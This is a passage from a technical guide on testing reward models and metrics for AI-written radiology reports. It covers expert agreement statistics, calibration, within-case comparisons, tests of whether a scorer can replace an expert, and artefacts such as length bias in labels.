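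The RadRef study has the lowest agreement figures, perhaps because its two readers checked reports against the X-ray, without a reference report that could have made their answers more alike. Tau-b on omissions was 0.386, with a margin of error from 0.20 to 0.55. For false findings and omissions together, the ICC was 0.21 for one reader and 0.35 for the average of two. The standard formula for averaging more readers reproduces that increase and gives 0.61 for six readers and 0.76 for twelve. Few teams can afford twelve radiologists per report, so most will have to improve the question or the instructions as well as add readers.

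Experts can disagree just as much when asked directly which output they prefer. Ostmeier and colleagues showed two radiologists 100 X-rays, each with two reports by the same image-captioning model, and asked which report they preferred. They treated pairs on which the radiologists differed as ties and excluded them from the analysis. The accuracies and margins of error they report are consistent with about 53 remaining pairs. If that is right, the radiologists agreed little more often than expected by chance, possibly because both reports in many pairs were poor.

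### Measured agreement on outlines

Experts who outline a lesion can disagree about whether it is there and where its edge is. The best-known evidence comes from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans that four experienced radiologists each searched for lung nodules. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) reports 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more. All four marked only 928 of them, or 35%. Cho (2026), in a study of how image resolution limits the automatic outlining of small lung nodules, reports how many radiologists outlined each of 2,614 nodules up to 35 mm across: four outlined 33.9% of the nodules, three outlined 17.9%, two outlined 18.5%, and one outlined 29.2%.

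Researchers usually use the Dice score to measure how well two outlines match. The score is twice the overlap divided by the outlines' combined size, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. In *TriALS* (2026), two abdominal radiologists outlined liver lesions on CT scans from 16 cases. Their average Dice score was 0.742 on scans taken when injected contrast dye had reached the veins, and 0.574 on scans without dye.

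Neither average describes a typical case, because the radiologists either drew almost the same outline (a Dice near 1) or disagreed about whether a lesion was visible (a Dice of 0). As with reports, the agreement between two experts is not a ceiling, although *TriALS* treats it as the ceiling for human performance. The best program in the benchmark scored 0.791 on the scans with dye. With 16 cases, the 0.742 could plausibly be anything from 0.540 to 0.934.

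The rule for scoring missed lesions can change a Dice score more than differences between the experts do. *LUCQUE* (2026), a lung screening dataset, calculates Dice only for nodules that match between two readings. Suppose two readers draw identical outlines for three lesions and one of them misses a fourth. Their average Dice score is 1.0 under that rule, but 0.75 if the missed lesion counts as 0. A team should report how often experts find the same lesions and, separately, how closely their outlines agree on the lesions they both found.

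QUBIQ is a set of scans released for a competition and intended for studying how experts' outlines differ. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation with Multi-decoder U-Net* (2021), it has seven experts' outlines for each of 39 brain-growth scans, six for each of 55 prostate scans, and three for each of 32 brain-tumour scans and 24 kidney scans. With six or seven outlines per scan, rather than two, researchers can estimate what share of experts would include each point.

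### Why experts disagree

An agreement statistic combines disagreements that need different remedies. Some are slips, such as when a tired radiologist overlooks a nodule or clicks on the wrong report. In *RadCLARE*, two radiologists searched 1,000 reports for errors and had a kappa of 0.77 on finding them. When both found an error, their agreement on its type was 0.94 by Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa but less distorted by rare answers. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that noticing an error was harder than classifying it. Repeat readings by the same expert, like those in *LUCQUE*, measure slips. If an expert disagrees with her own earlier readings almost as often as with a colleague's, slips and wavering judgement explain most of the disagreement.

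Careless errors cannot explain most of the disagreement between radiologists in LIDC-IDRI. Each radiologist first read the scans independently, then saw the anonymised marks of the other three and could revise their own. Anyone who had overlooked a nodule had a second chance to mark it, yet many nodules still have only one radiologist's outline.

Experts also disagree because hospitals and training programmes teach different habits. *CRIMSON* leaves expected, harmless findings out of its score because radiologists vary so much in whether they report them. In the study of residents' reports, one reader dismissed a difference between two reports with "this is stylistic". Habits differ in drawing outlines too, and the 2021 study of QUBIQ describes its experts as having followed inconsistent rules. The hospital that will use the system should settle such differences with written rules, such as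 one on whether to mention a mildly curved aorta.

Experts may also agree on what they see but differ in how much risk they accept. Suppose two radiologists both think a small nodule has a 2% chance of being cancer. The first recommends a follow-up scan for anything above 1% and the second only above 5%, so only the first calls a missing recommendation a significant error. Similarly, two driving instructors may agree that a car would pass a cyclist with a metre to spare but disagree about whether that is enough.

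The ReXVal radiologists seem to have applied different thresholds. One pair differed by an average of only 0.5 significant errors per report, and another by nearly 1.4. Ostmeier and colleagues also found a statistically significant shift from the group's average in all six radiologists' counts. Random slips alone would be unlikely to produce that, but the test cannot distinguish differences in risk tolerance from differences in counting habits. A team can separate them by asking experts separately how likely the finding is to be real and what the doctor should do about it. If experts agree on the likelihood but not on the action, the hospital needs a policy on acceptable risk, because more medical evidence about the image will not settle the disagreement.

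Experts sometimes disagree because the image does not contain the answer. *TriALS* comes close to a controlled experiment on this, because the same two radiologists outlined lesions on liver scans with and without dye. When the dye was in the veins, 83% of the lesions one radiologist marked matched the other's marks, but only 33% did without dye. The radiologists' training and habits were the same both times, so the missing information is the most likely cause, although 16 cases is a small sample. They needed another scan rather than a more careful reading, and a draft report on the scan without dye should express doubt.

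### One label or the spread of opinion

Most teams combine the experts' answers into a single label. There is a strong case for this when disagreement comes from slips, because voting cancels them out. In the chest X-ray study with a kappa of about 0.90, individual readers agreed with one another on 94.83% of X-rays, while the majority of three radiologists agreed with the doctor who had written the original report on 98.36%. A single label is also simpler to train on, and someone eventually has to make a single decision about whether to treat the patient.

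The rule for reaching consensus can change the result of a test. *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity in CT Lung Nodule* (2026) counts a nodule in the LIDC-IDRI dataset only if all four radiologists marked it, and reports that a detection program found 84.8% of these nodules. An earlier study of the same program required three radiologists and reported 78.2%. The stricter rule had removed the less obvious nodules from the test.

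Some studies use looser rules. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) requires two of three radiologists to agree on a nodule's location, and applies the same two-thirds rule to the outline. Cho follows the usual convention for LIDC-IDRI and keeps every point that at least half of the available outlines include. Only one radiologist outlined 29.2% of the nodules, so the "consensus" for these is one person's opinion, and the label doesn't indicate this.

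The alternative is to keep the spread of expert opinion. In one variant of the method in *Annotator Consensus Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Diffusion Models* (2023), the program learns to predict the fraction of experts who marked each point, so a point that four of seven experts included gets a target of 0.57. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) tests whether a program's uncertainty matches the experts' disagreement. The researchers mapped how divided the experts were at each point of a scan, then correlated that map with the program's uncertainty. On both datasets, one of them the prostate scans from QUBIQ, their method matched the experts' map better than the existing methods did.

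Matching the experts' disagreement is only worthwhile if it comes from real uncertainty. *QU-BraTS* (2021), a report on a brain tumour competition, warns that differences between raters can reflect their institutions' biases, in which case they do not directly measure true uncertainty. If three experts learned to include the swelling around a tumour and three learned to leave it out, a program that reproduces their split will appear unsure about a region that all six can see clearly.

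The same choice arises with preferences. Suppose two of three radiologists prefer draft A. A majority label records only that A won, so the reward model's penalty keeps shrinking as it widens the gap between the two scores. Training on all three votes preserves the disagreement, because the penalty is smallest when the model predicts a two-thirds probability that a radiologist prefers A, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.69 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

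Even this does not record why they were split. If half the radiologists strongly prefer a brief report and half strongly prefer a detailed one, the two drafts get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared. Researchers working on chatbots have therefore built reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each output, for example a mean *μ* and a spread *σ*. If the scores follow a bell curve and vary independently, then

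$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the standard bell curve. If draft A's mean is 0.8 higher, the model predicts that 71% of experts will prefer it when both spreads are 1, but only 57% when both are 3.

In safety-critical work, the spread of expert ratings can matter more than their mean. Suppose five radiologists use RadPref's scale, on which a 1 can mean that a report is dangerous. All five give draft A a 4. Four give draft B a 5, and the fifth gives it a 1. Draft B has the higher average, 4.2 against 4.0, so a reward model that predicts only averages will score it higher. A model that predicts the distribution of ratings lets developers penalise outputs that even a few experts would consider dangerous. But the fifth radiologist may have misread the report, so developers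 should ask her about the rating before training on it.

Keeping the spread of opinion is expensive because measuring it takes many experts. If 70% of radiologists would prefer draft A and 30% draft B, a panel of three will be unanimous 37% of the time, which hides the disagreement. Single comparisons also make it hard to tell a small difference in quality from a wide spread of opinion, since both bring the predicted preference close to 50%. Ratings from several experts on the same output make the two easier to tell apart.

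The better approach therefore depends on why the experts disagree. A team can correct mistakes, settle differences in labelling conventions with a written rule, and then use one label. If experts disagree because they accept different levels of risk or because the image is ambiguous, a single label would train the reward model to be more certain than the experts are.

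## Testing the reward model on new cases and new experts

Once a team has collected expert judgements and measured how far the experts agree, it can test the reward model itself. The test has five steps:

1. Freeze the reward model, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results.
2. Use it to score outputs for cases that played no part in its training.
3. Pair up the outputs for each case, and count how often the output that experts preferred has the higher score.
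4. Count the ties, and check whether the size of the score gap predicts how often experts choose each output.
5. Compare the result with how often the experts agree with one another on the same pairs.

The same reward model can look good or bad in this test, depending on which cases, experts and pairs the team chooses.

### What has to be new

Teams should assign whole patients to either training or testing, rather than splitting a dataset at random, item by item. If three of the four drafts for an X-ray are in the training set and the fourth is in the test set, the reward model has already trained on experts' opinions about that X-ray. Separating two X-rays of one patient causes the same problem. One dataset that Schwartz and colleagues used has 498 X-ray studies from 361 patients, so a random split would put some patients in both sets.

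The test set should also include reports from hospitals left out of training. *RadReason* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a scorer on 3,968 reports that GPT-4 had written from 1,000 reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one Boston hospital. It tested the scorer on ReXVal, whose X-rays come from the same collection, so the result can't show whether the scorer would work at a hospital where radiologists write differently.

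Testing a reward model against new experts matters as much as testing it on new patients. In the RadRef reader study, two radiologists counted the omissions in 100 AI-written reports. Schwartz and colleagues then measured how often each of ten metrics put two reports in the same order as each reader did. Eight of the metrics did significantly better than chance against the first reader, but none did against the second. CRIMSON scored 63.1% against the first reader and 49.2% against the second. A team that had recruited only the first reader would have concluded that most of these metrics can detect omissions.

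The test should also include outputs from models that supplied none of the training data. Corbière and colleagues found that every pair in the released version of RadPref compares a draft by MedGemma with a report written by GPT, which is less variety than the dataset's description suggests. If radiologists usually prefer one of the two models, a scorer can do well by recognising that model's writing style. Testing on pairs of drafts from the same model prevents this.

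Finally, somebody other than the reward model's developers should build at least one test. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models that score answers to questions about everyday images and videos. One model, MM-RLHF-Reward, picked the preferred answer 85.0% of the time on its own developers' test but only 51.0% on another test, where guessing would give 50%. Yang and colleagues also built two new tests. For one, people ranked eight models' answers to 240 questions about images. The other has 495 questions about videos, with answers from 19 models.

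In a similar example from radiology, *CRIMSON* reports that its metric ranked the reports correctly in all 30 RadJudge cases, while the next best metric, GREEN, did so in 10. The same team wrote the metric and the cases. On ReXVal, which is older than CRIMSON but shares one author with it, the paper reports that the two metrics correlated almost equally with radiologists' counts of significant errors (0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON and 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN).

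### Accuracy, ties and calibration

The basic result is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the experts' preferred output has the higher score. How a team treats ties can change it a lot. Schwartz and colleagues' metric, RadRef, uses an AI model to estimate from the X-ray how likely each of 69 findings is, and then scores a report's claims against those estimates. On ReXVal it put 73.1% of pairs in the same order as the radiologists, but this figure covers only pairs to which it gave two different scores. It tied the other 38.2%. If each tie counts as half a success, as it would if a coin decided, the accuracy is

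$$0.618 \times 73.1\% + 0.382 \times 50\% = 64.3\%$$

CRIMSON leads RadRef by 3.8 points without the ties and by 8.3 points with them.

A design change can raise accuracy on untied pairs just by creating more ties. When Schwartz and colleagues made RadRef count only the most specific version of each finding, its accuracy on untied pairs rose from 68.6% to 73.1%, but its share of ties rose from 29.5% to 38.2%. If ties get half credit, the gain shrinks from 4.5 points to about 1.2. Ties also matter for tuning, because the system learns nothing from two drafts with the same score. Corbière and colleagues' metric, RadMatch, counts errors in whole numbers, and it gave both reports the same score in 26 of the 100 RadPref cases.

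Accuracy does not measure the size of the score gap, although the gap often determines how strongly tuning pushes the system towards one output. Calibration tests whether the gap correctly predicts how often experts choose the higher-scoring output. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.39 predicts that they will choose it 80% of the time. To check this, testers group the pairs by predicted probability and count the experts' choices in each group. If experts chose the higher-scoring output in only 130 of 200 pairs with predictions near 80%, the true rate is about 65% and the reward model is overconfident.

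A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the mismatch over all groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert p_b - f_b \rvert$$

Here *n_b* is the number of pairs in group *b*, *N* is the total number of pairs, *p_b* is the average prediction and *f_b* is how often experts chose the favoured output. Each group has to be fairly large, because with 50 pairs an observed rate of 80% has a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

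Developers can often correct general overconfidence without retraining. A 65% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.62, so dividing every gap by about 2.2 would correct the overconfidence in the example group without changing any ranking. Developers should choose the divisor on one set of cases and check it on another. A single divisor can't correct both errors if the reward model is overconfident about collapsed lungs and underconfident about heart size, so testers should also check calibration separately for dangerous findings and for each hospital.

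The main radiology metrics don't predict how often experts will prefer a report, so nobody can check their calibration in this sense. The closest evidence comes from the error counts of RadMatch, which has a language model list the findings in the draft and reference reports, match the two lists and grade the differences. On ReXVal, RadMatch's rankings agreed equally well with radiologists using Gemma 4 or GPT-4.1 (a tau-b of 0.79), but it found 1.46 errors per report with Gemma 4 and 1.62 with GPT-4.1.

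The mismatch with radiologists is larger for significant errors. RadMatch counted 1.15 per body CT report, while radiologists counted 0.77. In RadEvalExpert, it counted 2.18 per report, while radiologists counted 3.94. A rule such as "reject any draft with more than two significant errors" would therefore tend to be too strict on the body CT reports and too lenient on RadEvalExpert.

### Comparing outputs within one case

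During tuning, a reward model has to rank outputs for the same image. Many published tests instead pool reports about different patients, so a scorer can do well by recognising difficult cases.

Suppose two drafts for a healthy patient have 0 and 1 errors, and two drafts for a very sick patient have 5 and 6. A scorer gives both of the healthy patient's drafts higher scores than the sick patient's, but ranks each patient's two drafts in the wrong order. The four drafts form six pairs, and the scorer correctly ranks the four pairs that compare different patients, so its pooled accuracy is 67%. But when tuning compares two drafts for the same patient, the scorer would choose the worse one every time.

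Pooled results mostly compare reports about different patients. The 200 reports in ReXVal form 19,900 pairs, and only 300 (1.5%) are about the same X-ray. The tau-b of 0.546 between report length and error counts in ReXVal comes from such pooling. In Corbière and colleagues' analysis, word count reached 0.59, almost as high as GREEN's 0.62. Length probably correlates with error counts because longer reports describe sicker patients and contain more statements that can be wrong.

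BLEU-4 is a metric that counts short runs of words shared with the reference report. Schwartz and colleagues found that it ordered 45.1% of pairs correctly within the same X-ray, which is no better than chance, and 70.7% when they pooled the patients. Pooling raised the scores of all the metrics that use a reference report by between 7.1 and 25.6 points, and BLEU-4 gained the most.

Better metrics also agree less with radiologists when the reports compared are all on the same case. GREEN's published tau-b on ReXVal is 0.63 when pooled, but Schwartz and colleagues measured 0.40 within the same X-ray. CRIMSON falls from 0.65 to 0.48. These drops may partly reflect which errors the radiologists counted, because the pooled figures cover all six types of error and the within-case figures cover only false findings and omissions. Corbière and colleagues avoided this mismatch with RadEvalExpert by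 using significant errors for both figures. RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON was 0.27 in the pooled data and 0.10 among reports on the same study.

Pooling can also make a scorer look worse than it is. RadRef's accuracy fell by 9.3 points when Schwartz and colleagues pooled the patients. A Bradley-Terry reward model is especially prone to this problem, because the arbitrary constant in each patient's scores can put a pooled ranking in the wrong order.

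### How many pairs a test needs

For *n* independent pairs and an accuracy of *p*, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 75% accuracy, the margin of error is 8.5 percentage points with 100 pairs and 2.7 with 1,000. With 100 pairs, a team could not tell a reward model that is 70% accurate from one that is 80% accurate.

Pairs from the same case are not independent, because a scorer that misjudges an unusual X-ray will probably misjudge several of its drafts. If each case supplies *m* pairs, and the correlation between results within a case is *ρ*, the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative is

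$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Four drafts per case make six pairs. If pairs from the same case have a correlation of 0.3, 600 pairs give as much information as 600/(1 + 5 × 0.3) = 240 independent ones. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error is then 5.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 when treating all 600 pairs as independent.

The loss can be larger in practice. RadRef scores 73.1% on ReXVal, with a 95% interval from 60.9% to 84.4%. About 55 independent pairs, or roughly one pair per X-ray, would give an interval that wide. Even CRIMSON's 8.3-point lead over RadRef is not statistically significant with 50 X-rays.

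Which design takes the least work depends on whether experts rate each draft separately or compare drafts in pairs. Estimating an accuracy of 75% with a margin of error of 5 points takes about 288 independent pairs. A team could get them from 288 cases with two drafts each or, if the correlation between pairs from the same case is 0.3, from 120 cases with four drafts each. Experts who rate drafts separately would read 480 drafts with the smaller set of cases, instead of 576. If they compare drafts in pairs, the smaller set takes more work, with 720 comparisons instead of 288. The larger set also includes more rare findings.

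More cases do not make up for having few experts. A margin of error calculated by resampling cases shows how much the result might vary with new patients and the same experts. The RadRef readers show how much it can change with different experts.

### Two tests of whether a scorer can replace an expert

Two statistical tests assess whether a scorer is good enough to stand in for an expert, which accuracy alone does not settle. Both compare the scorer with the experts' disagreement with one another.

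Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one expert at a time and ask whether the scorer or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. For each expert they calculate two shares. The first, *ρ*_scorer, is the share of items on which the scorer matches the others at least as well as the expert does. The second, *ρ*_expert, is the share on which the expert matches them at least as well as the scorer does. The scorer "wins" against that expert if the data show, with statistical significance, that

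$$\rho_{\text{scorer}} > \rho_{\text{expert}} - \varepsilon$$

The margin *ε* allows the scorer to be somewhat worse than a human annotator because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The scorer passes if it wins against at least half of the experts, after correcting for the number of experts tested. The test needs at least three experts and usually 50 to 100 items.

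Suppose three radiologists choose between drafts in 100 pairs, and the tester leaves out Dr Adams. The reward model matches the other two radiologists better than she does on 12 pairs, she matches them better on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the reward model scores 82% and Dr Adams scores 88%. Her lead of 6 points, with a standard error of 5.5, is significantly less than the 20 points allowed, so the reward model wins the comparison even though she matched her colleagues better on more pairs.

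A 20-point margin is lenient when mistakes can injure someone, and so is a rule that lets the scorer pass after losing to half of the experts. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter winning threshold for high-stakes work. An overall pass can also hide weaknesses. In one of their experiments, AI models rated five melanoma-related features in photographs of skin lesions. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six human annotators overall. But when the researchers tested each feature separately, the models passed on colour and struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

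The test works best when the same experts judge every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human judgements for each item, replaces one with the scorer's, and measures how far agreement falls. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. If the human trios have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so the mixed trios' disagreement may rise to 0.66, an alpha of 0.34. Every item still needs three human judgements, so the method can't be used on the body CT set or the RadRef reader study, which have only two per item.

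Omar and colleagues could check their test on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known correct labels. They tried 45 combinations of AI model and prompt. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Medical imaging has an older test, which Obuchowski and colleagues introduced in *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests* to find out whether a new imaging test can replace an existing one when nobody knows the true diagnosis. It compares two kinds of disagreement about the same patient:

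$$\gamma = E\big[(Y_{\text{new}} - Y_{\text{old}})^2\big] - E\big[(Y_{\text{old}} - Y'_{\text{old}})^2\big]$$

The first term is the average squared difference between a result from the new test and one from the old test. The second is the same quantity for two results from the old test. If *γ* is small, switching to the new test adds little to the disagreement doctors already see between results from the old one. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* applies the index to an AI program and three physicians who estimated children's bone age from X-rays. A team would use the index in a similar way to test a reward model.

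When the result is a choice between two drafts, coded as 0 or 1, each squared difference is 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they match. The index is then a difference between agreement rates, and *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* calculates it that way. If two radiologists agree with each other on 78% of pairs and the reward model agrees with a radiologist on 74%, *γ* is 4 percentage points. If resampling the cases gives an upper confidence limit of 8 points, the reward model passes if the allowed margin is 10 points but fails if it is 5.

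The team therefore has to choose the margin in advance and justify it. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, a study of hip angles in children, used a margin of 3 degrees, agreed beforehand. A reward model has no natural unit like degrees, but the team can decide how many extra wrong choices per hundred it would accept. The team should also run the test separately on pairs in which one draft contains a significant error. Otherwise a reward model could pass overall while regularly preferring drafts that miss a collapsed lung.

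### How current metrics compare with radiologists

The best-studied scorers in radiology are metrics that use language models to find errors. Developers can use them as rewards, although none of the four below was trained on a large set of expert preferences. The table gives their tau-b correlation with radiologists. The figures for RadRef and for comparisons within the same X-ray come from Schwartz and colleagues, and the rest come from Corbière and colleagues.

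| What the radiologists judged | Between experts | RadMatch | CRIMSON | GREEN | RadRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors, pooled | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.63 | |
| ReXVal, false findings and omissions, same X-ray | | | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors, pooled | | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.18 | |
| RadPref, all errors, pooled | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.62 | |
| RadPref, significant errors, pooled | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | |
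| Body CT, all errors, pooled | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.16 | |
| Body CT, significant errors, pooled | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.16 | |
| RadRef study, omissions, same X-ray | 0.39 | | | | 0.30 |

RadMatch leads in every row where it appears, but all of those rows pool different patients. RadMatch and CRIMSON tied on the comparison closest to a reward model's task. For each of the 100 RadPref cases, Corbière and colleagues compared the difference between a metric's two scores with the difference between the radiologists' two ratings. Both metrics had a tau-b of 0.64.

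GREEN falls from 0.63 on ReXVal to 0.16 on body CT, which is a good reason to test a metric again before using it on a new kind of scan. GREEN was built for chest X-rays, and CT reports are longer and full of measurements.

A much simpler scorer also does well. Corbière and colleagues prompted the language model inside RadMatch once for the number of significant errors, without the lists and matching. This count had a tau-b of 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.66 on all errors in body CT, where the full RadMatch procedure reached 0.53. But in the CT reports it tracked insignificant errors (0.46) about as closely as significant ones (0.42). RadMatch's count of significant errors separated them much better, with 0.17 for insignificant errors and 0.45 for significant ones.

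### What "reaches expert agreement" means

On significant errors in body CT, RadMatch's agreement with the radiologists (0.45) is slightly higher than their agreement with each other (0.40). Corbière and colleagues describe this as reaching inter-expert agreement, which is true in the narrow sense that RadMatch orders these reports about as consistently with one radiologist as a second radiologist would. On all errors, it clearly falls short, at 0.53 against 0.69. The standard is easier to meet on significant errors because the radiologists agree less with each other, and RadMatch's own agreement with them is also lower there.

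A scorer that only matches a weak standard can still improve a lot. If these figures were ordinary correlations and the radiologists' errors were independent, a perfect scorer's correlation with a single radiologist would be about √0.40, or 0.63.

The overall figure is also a poor guide to particular types of error. Invented findings make up 57% of the errors that the radiologists logged in the CT reports, so the total mostly reflects them. RadMatch's total error count has a tau-b of 0.63 with the number of invented findings but only 0.08 with the number of missed findings. The radiologists agree with one another on missed findings at 0.66. Corbière and colleagues did not test a separate RadMatch count of missed findings, which might match the radiologists' counts better. But a developer who used the total as a reward could not assume that it would discourage missed findings in CT reports.

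Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's individual decisions on 60 studies. RadMatch had graded 100 errors as significant, and the radiologists agreed with 75 of those grades. They considered 88 errors significant in total, including 13 that RadMatch had missed or graded too low. The radiologists could see RadMatch's decisions while they worked, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

When experts hardly agree, even a useless scorer can pass a replacement test. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that a random scorer never passed their test when human agreement, measured by alpha, was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. If experts are choosing between two drafts and pick the first and second equally often, an alpha of 0.2 means they agree on about 60% of pairs.

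The other two tests have the same weakness. If radiologists chose between drafts by tossing a coin, a random reward model would agree with them as often as they agree with each other, so *γ* would be zero and the reward model would count as interchangeable with a radiologist. It would also usually pass Calderon and colleagues' test, although they expect weak agreement to make that test harder to pass. With three coin-tossing radiologists and 100 pairs, the average difference between the random reward model and each radiologist is zero, with a standard error of 5 points, so the 20-point margin is four standard errors away.

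Real judgements can come close to this. The two radiologists who compared pairs of captioning-model reports for GREEN seem to have agreed little more often than chance. A team with data like theirs should improve the question, the instructions or the choice of drafts before testing any scorer against the answers.

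## Telling expert judgement from annotator artefacts

A reward model can agree with experts on new cases for the wrong reason. If a team generates pairs of drafts in which the better draft is usually longer, a scorer that only counts words will match the experts on most pairs. It will also match them on new patients if the team generates the test pairs the same way. Length is then an annotator artefact, a regularity in the labels that comes from how the team collected them rather than from the quality of the outputs.

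New cases cannot expose an artefact that the training and test sets share, so testers have to name the feature they suspect. They can then measure how well that feature alone predicts the labels, or change it while keeping the rest of the output the same and see whether the reward changes.

### How artefacts get into the labels

Length can bias labels for or against longer text. Radiologists who count errors find more of them in longer reports, whereas people choosing between two answers may take length as a sign of care. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of preferences between answers to questions about everyday images. The longer answer was preferred in 67.8% of pairs in one set but 31.5% in another, so scorers trained on the two sets could learn opposite length biases.

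House style affects scores through the reference report or the experts' training. Some radiologists list every normal structure, and others write one line saying the chest is normal. A metric that compares texts scores a draft higher when it is phrased like the reference, and a radiologist may rate a draft higher when it reads like her own hospital's reports.

When one system's drafts are better on average, anything that identifies the system, such as a phrase it often uses, also predicts the label. RadPref may have this problem, because Corbière and colleagues found a MedGemma draft and a GPT-written report in every released pair. *CRIMSON* lists a wider range of sources, which is consistent with this finding only if GPT also rewrote the reports taken from other patients. The released files are probably the better guide to what a test on RadPref measures. If radiologists preferred the same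 source in 80 of the 100 cases, a scorer that only recognised that source and always chose it would be 80% accurate.

An expert who cannot decide between two drafts may tend to pick the one on the left. If the software always puts the new model's draft there, the labels will favour the new model. Randomising the placement removes this bias, but the habit still adds noise.

When one person labels everything, nobody can separate that person's habits from their expertise. An annotator who dislikes crossing lane markings will mark down paths that cross them, and a reward model can predict those labels accurately without reflecting what other drivers think.

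An AI labeller can also leave recurring patterns in the text it writes. POVID, one of the datasets that Li and colleagues examined, pairs good answers with copies that contain inserted errors. These insertions often added details irrelevant to the question, so a scorer could spot the bad answer without checking the image. The reports that GPT-4 altered to train ReFINE may contain similar patterns.

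For systems that output images, the artefact can be visual. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine reward models on filling in missing parts of pictures. One, HPSv2, gave higher scores to bright, detailed and colourful results, while another, PickScore, tended to do the opposite. Pictures made to please are very different from medical scans, but a reward model for tumour outlines could similarly come to give higher scores to smooth edges.

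### Baselines that see only the suspected feature

The cheapest test needs no new labels. Testers score the outputs on the suspected feature alone and compare the result with the reward model's.

Corbière and colleagues compared word count with automated metrics. On RadEvalExpert, word count had a tau-b of 0.24 with the number of significant errors, slightly higher than CRIMSON (0.23) and GREEN (0.19). The two metrics' agreement with radiologists on this set is therefore no evidence of clinical judgement, though this does not prove that they respond to length. RadMatch reached 0.52 on the same reports, so closer agreement was possible. On the body CT reports, whose lengths the researchers had balanced, word count fell to 0.02 but CRIMSON still reached 0.44, which length cannot explain.

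Schwartz and colleagues tested a baseline that ranks higher whichever report asserts more findings. It ranked the radiologist's report above MAIRA-2's in 56.8% of studies, compared with 66.5% for RadRef. Against LLaVA-Rad, the other report-writing model, the figures were 62.2% for the baseline and 64.1% for RadRef. Using the X-ray therefore added about ten percentage points in the first comparison but only about two in the second.

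Balancing answer pairs on one feature does not remove other artefacts. Li and colleagues trained scorers on text alone, then tested them on pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one exactly half the time. Accuracy fell only slightly because the text contained other clues, and people may not notice all of them. A scorer trained without the image is therefore a useful baseline even when nobody suspects a particular artefact.

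### The base rate in DriveCritic

A baseline can also use information that the scorer does not have. In the DriveCritic test set, which pairs human drivers' paths with library paths, the annotator preferred the human path in 608 of the 663 pairs that trade lane-keeping against progress, and in 304 of the 503 pairs that differ only in progress. Always choosing the human path would therefore match the annotator in 912 of 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%, slightly more than the 76.0% that Song and colleagues' trained critic achieved. They do not report the 78.2% figure, which comes from adding up their counts.

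The gap is small enough to be chance, and the critic's input doesn't label the human path, so the comparison shows only a possible shortcut. But the input does contain clues to which path is human. The critic receives each path's scores for lane-keeping and progress, and in the progress-only pairs the human path always has the lower progress score. In the other group, the selection rules reveal the human path in some pairs. A human path that leaves its lane must have a progress score of at least 0.88, so if the path that leaves the lane scores less than that, the human drove the other one. The shapes of the paths on the map may also be clues.

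Song and colleagues guarded against one shortcut. In their first set of lane-keeping pairs, the human had always left the lane, so a critic could have learned to choose whichever path left it. They added mirrored pairs in which the human stays in the lane and the library path leaves it. A critic can't succeed on both kinds of pair by choosing the path that leaves the lane, but it could still succeed by choosing the human path, which the annotator nearly always preferred in both.

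The training labels make a reward model more likely to learn the human-path rule, because 58% of them were assigned by assuming that the human path was better. If the test set is representative, about 8% of those labels are wrong, and all the wrong ones favour the human path. GPT-5 labelled the rest using instructions distilled from the annotator's guideline, and it matched the annotator on 82% of the equivalent test pairs.

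The critic's written reasoning cannot show whether it learned expert judgement or annotator artefacts either. For 1,100 training pairs, GPT-5 received the label and wrote an argument for it, and the critic learned to imitate those arguments. The critic could therefore judge a pair by recognising the human path and still write a sensible explanation about a parked van.

Three further tests would help. Testers could report accuracy separately for the 254 pairs in which the annotator preferred the library path. A critic that relied on recognising human driving would do badly on these pairs, but the overall accuracy of 76.0% is possible whether the critic got all of them right or none. Testers could also train a simple classifier on the critic's inputs to see how easily it can identify the human path. Finally, they could ask people to compare pairs of library paths, where recognising human driving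 would not help the critic.

### Swapping the order

A reward model that scores each output separately gives the same scores in either order, but the verdict of a judge that reads both at once may depend on which comes first. Presenting every pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes tests for this.

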